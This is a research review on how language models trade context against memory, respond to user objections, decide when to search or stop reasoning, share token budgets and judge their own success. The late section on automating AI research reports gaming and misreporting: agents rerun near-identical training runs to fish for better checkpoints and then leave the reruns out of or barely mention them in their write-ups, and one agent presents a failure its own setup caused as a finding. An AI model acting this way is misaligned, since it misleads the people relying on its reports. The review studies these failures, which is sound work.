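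When the prompt told the models to use only the document, they almost always did. This instruction had a larger effect than anything else in the study. A model that bases its answer on a false sentence may therefore be treating the sentence as part of the task without believing it. Someone who asks what name a document gives for the director wants the name in the document, but when a prompt simply places a sentence before a question, it is unclear whether the user wants the document's answer.

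We would expect this difference between famous and obscure subjects if the models used their confidence, since their training data includes more about famous ones. But the difference doesn't show that the models yielded only when they should have. Without a document, they answered between 40% and 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases a model was replacing one wrong answer with another.

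Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, found that the phrasing of the question can matter more than all of these factors. They gave 31 open models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Changing only the form of the question shifted the rate at which Qwen3-14B gave the remembered answer by up to 95 percentage points. Larger models relied on memory more, which makes sense to the extent that they remember more. Post-training had no consistent effect. On average, it reduced reliance on memory by 13 points in Qwen3 models and increased it by 21 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

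Even irrelevant text changed the results. In Pythia 2.8B, an older model, inserting a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the probability of the false answer from 29% to 93%. The same passage lowered that probability in several newer models.

How often a model keeps its own answer also depends on the kind of question. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in ten languages. When a model had the right answer in memory, it still gave that answer after reading a false document 13.4% of the time on questions about people and other named subjects, and 28.4% of the time on questions that required reasoning. They attribute the difference to stronger resistance to false documents when an answer rests on several steps. The format may also contribute, because the reasoning questions had only two possible answers,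 and a model can pick the right one by chance much more easily than it can guess a name.

### The stated authority of a claim

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) tested whether models give a rumour less weight than an official record, as a sensible reader would, and which internal signals they use. One prompt stated that "The grass is definitely purple", and another described the same claim as an unverified rumour. The model then had to complete a sentence about the colour of grass. Qwen2.5-7B gave the context's colour on about 90% of the prompts that stated the claim confidently and 14% of those that called it a rumour.

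The steering direction for authority was the difference in average activations between high- and low-authority prompts in which the context and the model's memory agreed. Adding four times this difference to the activations on the rumour prompts raised the share of answers that followed the context from 14% to 76%.

To test whether the model normally uses this direction, Shih and colleagues swapped the naturally occurring values along it between matched prompts, at eight layers, and left the rest of the activations alone. If *p*ₕ and *p*ₗ are the shares of answers that follow the context in high- and low-authority prompts, and *p*ₕ′ and *p*ₗ′ are the shares after the swap, their measure is

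gap closure = [(*p*ₗ′ − *p*ₗ) + (*p*ₕ − *p*ₕ′)] / (*p*ₕ − *p*ₗ)

The score was 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, and close to zero for random directions. The formula adds two shifts, so a swap that completely reversed the effect of authority would score 200%. Qwen's 68% means each swap reproduced about a third of the gap on average. The direction contributes to the choice, but most of authority's effect must work through other mechanisms.

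The direction also worked poorly on other subjects. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from those questions closed 57% of the gap, while the one learned from colours closed only 9%. With facts about US states and countries, a direction learned on one set identified high-authority prompts in the other almost perfectly. But swapping values along it hardly affected the answers, even though the wording itself changed them by 45 to 49 percentage points. Shih and colleagues swapped only one layer at a time in this test, which may have hidden a combined effect. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that reading one direction is enough to monitor how far a model trusts a source.

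These models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The word "definitely" should not be enough to make anyone doubt that grass is green. The models may have been completing the text they were given, as in the questions about film directors.

### The wording of a belief

People rarely state beliefs in the plain form that tests use. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) expressed 3,462 false beliefs in 19 ways each and tested 16 models with 1 to 30 billion weights. For example, after a claim that London is the capital of France, they asked whether the capital was London and, separately, whether it was Paris. A model counted as following the claim only if it answered yes to the first and no to the second. They used only facts that the model had answered correctly without the claim.

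On average across all the models, the most persuasive wordings included commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and the tone adults use with small children. The least persuasive included hedged claims, questions, counterfactuals and reports of what someone else, such as a brother, believes.

Some of this is good judgement, since a hedge or a brother's opinion is weaker evidence than a reference book. But baby talk and emotional appeals are not evidence, and anyone can write that an authority supports a claim. Suppositions were also among the most persuasive forms, though a model that answers "London" after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may have understood the request correctly. Larger models and post-trained models generally followed false claims less often, but post-training made Qwen3-8B follow them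 18.1% more.

In Shih and colleagues' experiments, changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" moved Qwen's answers by only about one percentage point. Describing the claim as a rumour had a much larger effect.

### When the user disagrees

A user who replies "That's wrong" is also a source. How much the reply should count depends on how often users object to wrong answers compared with right ones. If they object to 60% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, an objection is three times as likely when the answer is wrong. A model that was 80% sure of its answer should then be 57% sure, which is a reason to check the answer but not yet to abandon it. If the same user repeats the objection without a new argument, the repetition adds almost no evidence. How much an objection should count also depends on the subject, since users know much more about their own dog's weight than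 about when a bridge opened.

In some similar prompts, Jeripity Venkata reminded the model of its earlier answer, stated a different one without evidence and asked the question again. When the earlier answer was right, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one 98% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 93% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick at least switched less often when its first answer was right (57%) than when it was wrong (83%). These rates probably overstate how often an ordinary objection would succeed, because the false statement followed the word "Now", which a model could take to mean that the facts had changed.

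In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared models' changes of mind with an ideal standard. A model chose between two latitudes for a city. It then received advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100%, and answered again. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from the model's token probabilities, so the model, unlike a person, had no memory of giving a rating.

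Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first choice was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence, although its own earlier choice was not new evidence. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Simple copying can't explain the effect, because on an easy task Gemma usually corrected a wrong answer that researchers had substituted for its own.

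Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would, while supporting advice moved it about the right amount. The next table shows the initial confidence below which Gemma usually switched to the adviser's answer. With two options, the ideal cutoff is the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal cutoff | Gemma's cutoff |
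|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a two-way choice is guessing and should never change anyone's mind. Yet Gemma tended to give up answers in which it had up to 77% confidence.

In a normal conversation, the model's earlier answers are visible to it, so both biases operate at once and partly cancel. When the advice opposed its answer, Gemma's final confidence was on average 0.09 too high with that answer visible and 0.30 too low with it hidden. This partial cancellation offers little protection in other settings, because a longer conversation or a more insistent critic could change the balance.

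Kumaran and colleagues also found both biases in Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o. They suggest that training on human preferences may make models defer to criticism, but they doubt that sycophancy fully explains the results, because it should also make models give too much weight to agreement. The adviser in their experiment was an imaginary model with a stated accuracy. A real user doesn't state an accuracy and may offer an argument, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

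### When memory is out of date

A model's memory stops at the end of its training data. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of football's World Cup. In the memory of a model trained before the 2026 final, Argentina are the men's world champions, so a page reporting that Spain beat Argentina in that final appears to contradict it. But the two claims are about different dates. The model's memory was correct before the final, and it contains no evidence about the final itself.

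The chance that a remembered fact still holds depends on how often such facts change. If changes occur at random, an average of λ times a year, then after *t* years

chance that memory is still right = *m* · e^(−λ*t*),

where *m* is the chance that it was right when the training data ended. An opening date has a λ of zero. For an office that changes hands every four years on average, λ is 0.25, so a name that was 95% certain is only 58% certain two years later. A page that is right 90% of the time and gives a new name should then win easily, by about 6.6 to 1. A model that still puts its memory at 95% will reject the page. Its calibration could have been perfect when its training data ended, and it would still be overconfident now.

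To make this adjustment, a model needs today's date, the page's publication date and the approximate end date of its training data. It should defer less to a page published before that end date, because the training data may already include the page, along with later corrections.

There is some evidence that models accept new information readily when they know little that contradicts it. ClashEval's questions about recent news mostly asked for details GPT-4o had never seen, such as a number in a news report. It answered 8.8% of them correctly without a document and 97.1% with the right one. Its average token probability on these questions was 47%, so it was badly overconfident, though it was less confident than on most other subjects. Models are less willing to give up a confident memory that used to be right.

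Jeripity Venkata's results are a concern here because models held on to their answers most firmly when the subject was famous. Holding firm helps with a fixed fact, such as who directed a well-known film, but the leader of a large country is also famous and can change overnight. The study found no evidence that models yielded more on subjects with frequently edited entries in Wikidata, a public database. But this was a weak test of whether models recognise what can change, because most of the facts in the study were permanent and editors may revise an entry for many reasons.

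Resistance to surprising values can also make a model reject correct ones. It protects a user from a tenfold error in a drug dose, but a company's share price can be many times higher than the model remembers. Making the model more willing to believe such reports would also make it easier to mislead, because a page can report a resignation that never happened. For an event after the training data ends, the model's memory can only indicate whether such a change is plausible. To find out whether it happened, the model needs a second page that does not depend on the first.

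## Deciding when to think longer, look something up or stop

Looking up a second source takes time and money, and may only confirm what the model was already going to say. A model can also write thousands of extra tokens of reasoning and still give the answer it started with. The theory of rational metareasoning treats each search or step of thought as an action worth taking only if its expected benefit outweighs the resources it uses.

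### What a search is worth

The idea is much older than language models. I. J. Good suggested in 1968 that a chess program could choose which moves to explore by how much exploring each one was likely to improve its decision, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012). Eric Horvitz applied similar reasoning to medicine, where a delay can harm the patient, so a quick approximation can be worth more than an exact analysis that arrives late (*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, 1987).

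Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the general theory. Its central quantity is the value of computation, which De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, define in a form equivalent to

VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[maxₐ *U*(*a* | *b*′)] − maxₐ *U*(*a* | *b*) − cost(*c*)

*b* is the system's current beliefs, *b*′ is its beliefs after the computation *c*, and *U*(*a* | *b*) is the payoff it expects from action *a* given *b*. E is the average over the beliefs the computation might produce. The system should perform the computation with the highest value, and stop and act when no computation has a value above zero.

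Suppose a model is 60% sure that a bridge opened in 1932. A right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10 and "I don't know" earns 0, so answering at once earns 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. The model can first run a search, which has a 1-point deduction and will move its confidence to 90% or 30% with equal chance. At 90%, answering earns 8 points on average. At 30%, it loses 4 on average, so the model should say "I don't know" and get 0. Searching therefore raises the average from 2 points to 4, a gain of 1 point after the deduction.

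Searching helps only when it changes the model's decision. A model that is wrongly sure of its answer expects no such change, so it expects no gain from searching. The numbers above imply that the search supports the model's answer 75% of the time when the answer is right and 12.5% of the time when it is wrong. The table applies the same search to other starting points.

| Confidence before | After a supporting result | After an opposing result | Value of the search before its cost |
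|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0 |

A model that puts its chance of being right at 95% would answer regardless of what a search found, so it skips the search. If its true chance is 60%, it earns 2 points on average, when it could have earned 3 by searching. Underconfidence also lowers the score. A model that is right 95% of the time but puts its chance at 60% loses points for searching and then declines to answer whenever the result contradicts it. It earns about 6.1 points on average, when it could have earned 9 by answering at once.

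With these payoffs, the search is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is between about 26% and 69%. Below that range, even a supporting result rarely makes the answer worth giving. The lower limit applies to a search that only tests the model's answer, because a search that can supply a new date is useful even when the model's own answer is only a guess.

### Estimating the value cheaply

A system usually can't calculate the exact value of a further computation. That value depends partly on the later computations it makes possible, as *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) points out, so the system would have to consider every sequence of searches and results. The calculation also takes some of the time it is meant to save. The system could ask whether the calculation is worth doing, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on without end.

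Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, end this regress by using a formula worked out in advance and treating the cost of applying it as a small constant. In one of their models, the quality of an answer after *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*kt*), and each second of delay costs *c*. The system should stop when another moment of thought would improve the answer by exactly as much as it costs:

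*t** = ln(*k*/*c*) / *k*

With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the best stopping time is 9.2 seconds. Doubling *c*, the loss per second of delay, cuts it to 2.2 seconds. If *c* is at least *k*, the system should act at once.

Planning how to think can waste computation. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), a good reasoner that tries to choose its computations perfectly will often do worse than one that doesn't try, because both reach the same solution and the second uses less computation. A reasoner that does a moderate amount of this planning can do better than either.

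The most common approximation is to look one step ahead, valuing each computation as if it were the last. This goes wrong when one result can't change the decision but two can. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, the payoffs are as before, and each page it could check either supports or contradicts the answer and is right 80% of the time. One contradiction lowers its confidence to 69%, so it would still answer, and under the one-step rule a search has no value. A second, independent contradiction would lower its confidence to 36%, so it should then decline. Checking one page, and another only if the first contradicts the answer, raises the expected score by 0.28 points before any deduction for searching. If each search deducts 0.1 points, the expected deduction is about 0.13, so the model should search.

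Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends a computation, the best policy would also perform one. The rule can therefore stop too early but never too late. Russell and Wefald concluded in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) that the assumption behind the rule does not hold in general. Their program for the board game Othello still used the rule to beat a standard search program soundly while examining far fewer positions.

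Hay and colleagues also show that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each computation. In the first bridge example, a perfect source would let the model answer only when it was right. It would then score 6 points on average, 4 more than by answering at once, so perfect information is worth 4 points. With a penalty of 1 point per search, the best policy makes at most four searches on average, though it may make more on a particular question if the evidence keeps cancelling out.

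Other approximations look several steps ahead but consider only one option at a time, or compare one option with its best alternative. A developer can also do most of the computation before the system runs, by calculating estimates or by training the system to make good choices directly.

### When software makes the choice

In many language-model systems, the model supplies a signal and separate software acts on it. The software might read the probability of the tokens in "1932", the model's stated confidence or the output of a correctness probe, and run a web search if the number falls below a fixed cutoff. The system uses this cutoff instead of estimating the value of computation. Like the threshold for answering, the right cutoff depends on how harmful an error would be, but also on how informative the search is likely to be.

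Software can use the same trigger to pass a question to a stronger model. In *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-weight Qwen model answer each question and state its confidence. If the confidence was below a cutoff, a 32-billion-weight model answered instead. They trained the small model with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for the gap between its stated confidence and its success rate over eight attempts. The table compares this method with using the large model for every question, on mathematics problems outside the training data.

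| Trigger for passing on a question | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Change in cost | Questions passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, original small model | −3.9 | −28.2% | 34.9% |
| Stated confidence, trained only for correctness | −7.0 | −71.2% | 14.0% |
| Average token probability, trained only for correctness | −7.1 | −78.3% | 4.5% |
| Probe, trained only for correctness | −3.7 | −42.2% | 25.2% |
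| Separate model that rates the question | −5.2 | −51.1% | 20.6% |
| Stated confidence, trained for calibration too | −1.7 | −21.5% | 35.5% |

An overconfident small model makes the system cheap but inaccurate, because it tries to answer questions it can't instead of passing them to the large model. On problems similar to the training data, the model trained only for correctness passed just 1% of questions to the large model, and the system's accuracy was 11.4 points below the large model's. With the calibrated version, the system lost only 1.5 points but saved just 6.7% of the cost, because the small model passed on 60% of the questions and the system had to run both models on those.

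Every system in the table used the same cutoff, the large model's average accuracy. The probe saved about twice as much as the calibrated model and lost 2 points more, so a higher cutoff might have made the two similar. The results support calibrating the signal, but a comparison at one cutoff does not show that stated confidence is a better trigger than a probe.

Software can also control how long a model thinks. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes budget forcing, which cuts off a model's reasoning at a limit or makes it continue, and budget guidance, which predicts how much reasoning remains and steers the model towards a target length. In early stopping, the software checks a probe or asks for an interim answer at intervals during the reasoning, and ends it when the probe's confidence is high or the answer has stopped changing.

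Early stopping makes sense if more thinking could no longer change the answer. But an answer that has stayed the same for a while may still change later, and a stable answer can be wrong, as when a model gives the same false date every time. Early stopping also requires a model that can give a usable answer when interrupted. In 1987, Horvitz called for programs whose partial results improve steadily with time, and some developers now train reasoning models to work this way.

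### When the model makes the choice

A model with a search tool searches by writing a request, which software carries out. The decision to search is therefore part of the text the model generates. Training shapes when it happens, and the model need not calculate the value of the search. For agents that operate computer programs, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same comparison of benefits and drawbacks to reasoning, gathering evidence and checking results. It notes that a tool may carry out actions as well as return information. Using a tool can therefore cause an unwanted change, such as a form submitted too early, as well as a delay.

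Models can set their own thinking budgets too. In TALE, a model estimates how many tokens a question needs, and the estimate goes into the prompt. SelfBudgeter trains a model to write a budget before reasoning, and AdaptThink uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to skip written reasoning.

De Sabbata and colleagues built a training reward from the value of computation. For a question *x* with the correct answer *y*, the reward for a piece of reasoning *z* is

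*R* = log π(*y* | *z*, *x*) − log π(*y* | *x*) − γ · length(*z*),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer and γ sets the price of each token. Reasoning that raises this probability from 20% to 80% gains 1.39 before the cost of its tokens, while reasoning that raises it from 90% to 99% gains only 0.10. The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained it on those with above-average rewards.

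They compared this with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on any reasoning that leads to the right answer. Across four sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B used 32% fewer tokens than with STaR (146 against 215) and was slightly more accurate (63.5% against 61.9%). The 3-billion-weight version used 23% fewer tokens. The models mainly saved tokens on questions they could answer without reasoning, so they had learned to adapt the length to the question and not just to write less. However, these models wrote a few hundred tokens per answer, while current reasoning models often write many thousands.

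In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) cite studies in which reasoning models used far too many tokens on trivial problems, known as overthinking, but abandoned promising approaches to hard ones too soon. In another study they cite, agents that kept analysing when they should have acted did worse at their tasks. This doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures, because harder tasks could lead to both longer reasoning and more errors.

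### Sharing a budget among several problems

When a model has a limited token budget, thinking longer about one problem leaves fewer tokens for the others. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. The models saw all the questions and their point values at the start, had one token budget for the whole exam, and could work in any order. A good strategy is to start with the questions that offer the most points per token.

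The models mostly worked on the exam questions in the order they appeared, with a correlation of 0.68 between a question's position and when the model worked on it. The correlation between a question's point value and the effort it received never averaged more than 0.11. On 20-question exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions.

Fan and colleagues estimated which questions offered each model the most points per token by letting it solve them one at a time with a large budget. In ten-question exams with random point values and the easiest questions first, the questions the models worked on overlapped 59% with the best choices, no more than chance would predict, and 76% with the earliest questions. About 32% of the reasoning went to questions that the same model had failed even with the large budget, though some of this was unavoidable because a model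 can't be certain in advance which questions it will fail.

The two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower on average when exams began with hard questions worth the fewest points than when the exams began with easy, high-value ones. A prompt that told models to plan their budget raised the share of questions that the smaller models attempted on long exams from 40% to 54%, but it did not increase how much point values affected their choices.

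Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R³-Bench*, found similar problems in stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In each contest, a model had six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with a shared budget of 20% or 80% of what it normally used. The researchers also ran every problem separately at several budget levels, then calculated the best way to divide the contest budget. In 71 of 72 comparisons, the model would have solved more problems with this division. With tools and the smaller budget, for example, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 1.80 abstract reasoning problems per contest, but would have solved 4.92 with the best division.

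That gap exaggerates what a model could achieve, since the best division uses results that no model has in advance and benefits from lucky runs. A fairer comparison is an equal split, which needs no such knowledge. In Fan and colleagues' exams, models that had to divide their own budget did better than an equal split with five questions, by 2.6 points on average, but all seven did worse with 20, by 5.0 points on average. Part of the difference may arise because seeing many questions at once distracts the models.

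Al Nazi and Roy Dipta separated planning from solving. They gave 20 models sets of about 30 problems and a budget equal to half of what the model had used to attempt them all. The model had to choose the problems, put them in order and assign tokens to each before solving any. Its score was

efficiency = (value of the plan − value of a random order) / (value of the best plan − value of a random order)

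The average score was 0.10 when only the total budget mattered, so the models chose and ordered problems little better than at random. It fell to −0.60 when the token assignments were binding and a problem earned nothing if its share was too small. The random order used for comparison had no binding assignments, so the negative score doesn't mean that the models assigned tokens worse than chance. Their assignments were still poor, since replacing them with equal shares, while keeping the model's choice and order of problems, recovered 57% of the loss.

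Software can improve on the model's choices, but not reliably. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested two versions of a rule that made agents try every problem once before working further on any of them. One version also limited repeated checks. At least one version raised the score in six of nine combinations of model and subject. Both versions helped all three models with programming, where running the code gives clear feedback, but both lowered Hy-3's score in abstract reasoning.

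Training can also teach a model to budget its tokens. Zhao, Tian and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to predict, before each problem, whether it would need under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or to skip the problem. Reinforcement learning then rewarded a right answer only if the prediction was also right. On tests of three problems, with the harder ones early and only 512 tokens in total, the model solved 0.93 problems on average, compared with 0.18 for the best prompting method on the untrained model. Much of that gain came from training in general, since a version trained without predicting token use solved 0.68. With 1,024 tokens, that version did slightly better (1.19 against 1.12), so predicting token use helped only when the budget was very tight.

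## Noticing errors and changing course during a task

A model can divide its budget sensibly and still fail if it doesn't react when something goes wrong. Suppose an agent is building a table of the opening dates of 200 bridges. Before it starts, it should judge whether its sources are good enough for the job. Halfway through, it might notice that 60 of the bridges are listed as opening on 1 January. It then has to find the cause, perhaps a conversion step that turns "1932" into "1 January 1932", and change its method. If the exact dates are in an archive that needs a password, it should ask the user. An agent can manage some of these steps and fail at others.

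### Predicting success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models were not generally better at this, except among the Claude models, where the more capable ones tended to be both better at it and less overconfident. The researchers turned off reasoning for this experiment because a reasoning model could have solved a short task before giving its estimate. The results may not hold for models that think before forecasting.

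Asking a model how good it is at a task seems to reveal less about its accuracy than looking at the probabilities it gives in particular cases. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), models estimated the probability of outcomes for individual cases. A model's rating of its own skill, based on a description of the task, was a comparatively unreliable guide to how well it did. But in many tasks, the model was more accurate on the cases to which it gave more extreme probabilities.

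Barkan and colleagues then tested whether models learn from experience. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each to solve one programming task. A success earned $1 and a failure lost $1, and the model could decline. It saw the results of all the contracts it had accepted so far. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. If the model accepts a share *t* of the tasks it can solve and a share *f* of those it can't, its average profit per contract is

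½ · (*t* − *f*)

A model that accepts every task or declines every task earns nothing, and one that chooses perfectly earns 50 cents. A model that accepts 70% of the tasks it can solve and 30% of those it can't earns 20 cents.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve. It could already tell the tasks apart to some extent, and it began to profit from this once it became more selective. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned almost nothing. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more, but the larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. No model fully corrected its overconfidence. Their average forecasts stayed above 50% even after they had failed about half of the tasks they tried.

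The models' choices were roughly rational given their own forecasts, but those forecasts were too high, so the models' main fault in this experiment was poor monitoring. They also tended to avoid risk, so a small fall in confidence made them turn down many more contracts.

### Tracking progress

An agent learns more about a task as it works, so its forecast of whether it will succeed should improve. Barkan and colleagues tested this with ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in software projects. Each model could use its tools up to 70 times per task and estimated its chance of success after each use.

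Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, while every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so their forecasts separated the two groups better in the early steps. In later steps, confidence in the attempts that would fail caught up, and the forecasts separated the groups worse than at the start. Several Sonnet models judged better again when the researchers asked them to reflect on their finished work. Most of the OpenAI models became better at telling success from failure as they worked.

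A developer who monitors an agent should therefore not treat rising confidence as a sign of progress. Models that reasoned before each step did no better than the others and sometimes worse. The newest models in the experiment were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may behave differently. The agents in *AgentTime* did recognise when a large project had gone badly, but they still greatly overestimated their scores.

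Prasad and Nguyen found that language models debating each other also grew more confident of winning as the debate went on. If only one side can win, the two sides' chances must add up to 100%, so they cannot both be right to become more confident. Liu and colleagues count this study among those that found models judge their own performance poorly. A debater has to argue for one side, so some of the confidence may be part of the role.

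Debaters and coding agents may both be overconfident partly because they keep rereading their own text. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, seeing its own earlier answer made Gemma overconfident. An agent that has written "this fix should work" twenty times may treat those sentences as evidence that it will.

### Reviewing work without outside help

Early attempts at self-correction used a simple procedure in which a model answers, rereads its answer and revises it. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models without outside feedback often made their answers worse in this way. Simple arithmetic helps explain why. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *r* the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

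accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*,

which is higher than *a* only if *r*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The table shows the effect of a review that repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones.

| Accuracy before review | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|
| 50% | 55% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 95% | 86.5% |

Asking models to review their answers can help a weak model but harm a strong one, because the strong model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that it might change. A model that is right 95% of the time becomes more accurate only if it corrects wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones. A model asked to look for mistakes may also assume that there are some, much as a user's objection can make it give up a right answer.

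Reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers encourages models to review their work well, because a model gets more reward if it catches a mistake before finishing and less if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. According to Liu and colleagues, reasoning models often check and reconsider their steps without being told to, and this behavior is associated with higher accuracy. Common failures still include repeating the same flawed step and giving a final answer that contradicts the reasoning.

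The usual reward does not improve a model's judgement of its finished answer. Sha and colleagues found that long reasoning can raise accuracy while making self-assessment worse. They tested a narrow range of tasks, so this may not be true in general, but it fits the results of Barkan and colleagues, who found that reasoning models forecast no better than the other models they tested.

One possible explanation is that reasoning removes the errors that are easiest to notice. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 problems wrong and doubts 30 of those 40 answers. If longer reasoning corrects 25 of the doubted answers, 15 wrong answers remain, and the model doubts five of them. Its accuracy has risen from 60% to 85%, but it now doubts a third of its wrong answers instead of three-quarters. That share would have fallen because reasoning corrected only answers the model doubted, not because the model had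 become worse at judging itself.

### What a test result adds

If a program crashes, it has a fault, however confident the model was that it would run. An agent that can run a reliable test doesn't change work that passes, so it no longer spoils right answers. Suppose the model that is right 80% of the time still repairs only 20% of its wrong answers per attempt. Its accuracy falls to 71% after three rounds of unaided review, but rises to 90% after three rounds in which a perfect test shows which answers are wrong. The model is equally good at making repairs in both cases, so the whole difference comes from knowing what to change.

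Real tests are less reliable because they check only what their writer thought of. A test that checks whether every bridge in the table has a valid date would pass all 60 bridges that supposedly opened on 1 January. When an agent writes both the program and the test, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. This may partly explain why some coding agents in *AgentTime* overestimated their scores on hidden tests.

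Tool feedback seems to help most when it is clear. This may be why the rule *R³-Bench* tested for allocating effort worked more reliably in programming than in abstract reasoning.

### Finding the cause and trying something else

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested agents on tasks from its own work in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra measured the abilities of other models with a token limit that was too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra noticed the missing answers but presented them as a key finding about the models, when its own setup had caused them. It could have told the two explanations apart by repeating a few of the failed runs with a higher limit.

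*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test of whether agents can change direction. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method. The target was to match the improvement from SDPO, a recent method that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method produced 15% of SDPO's improvement, but Sol seems to have copied it from methods it already had access to.

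When the agents stopped making progress, they reran almost identical training runs. Random variation makes some runs look better than others, so an agent that repeats a run often enough will eventually see an improvement, even if its method has no effect. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of ten such runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Both models recognised in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

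The agents noticed that the reruns were not real progress, but they did not use that knowledge to choose a better approach or warn the reader. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking (raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure), though they don't rule out genuine confusion.

Agents can also give up on a good approach too soon. Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. It started to implement the paper's method but abandoned it after several negative results. Since the method had worked for its inventors, the fault was more likely in Fable's implementation or settings than in the idea. An agent that can't find a fault in its own work can't tell whether to repair its method or replace it. These cases come from a single research problem and a few models, so they don't show how common such failures are.

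### Whether models act on what they know about themselves

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether self-knowledge leads to better decisions. It consists of eight experiments on 16 models, using 5,597 questions and tasks. Counting every combination of model, question, format and condition gives about 250,000 evaluation instances.

In the main experiment, each task had two parts that needed different skills. Wang had already measured each model's accuracy in eight subjects, and generally treated a subject as weak for a model if its accuracy there was below its own median. Wang then calculated

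confident failure rate = weak-subject parts the model attempted and got wrong / all weak-subject parts

Parts that the model declined or passed to a tool did not count as failures. The table gives the average rate under four conditions.

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its own abilities | 60.0% |
| Model sees its own scores | 60.5% |
| Model sees its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
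| Software uses the scores to hand parts over | 14.3% |

Seeing their scores made no difference to the models' decisions, but the instruction helped somewhat. The large drop in the last row is partly automatic, because a part that the software hands over can't count as a confident failure. Software that handed over everything would bring the rate to zero without solving anything. The share of the work that ends up right is a more useful measure, and it rose from 37.3% to 47.5% with a helper that solved 50.2% of the parts it received.

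Wang concludes that the models' problem is control, not monitoring. The second row supports this, since the models had the relevant information but did not act on it. But their own monitoring was also poor. Their average Brier score was 0.315, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by stating 50% for every answer.

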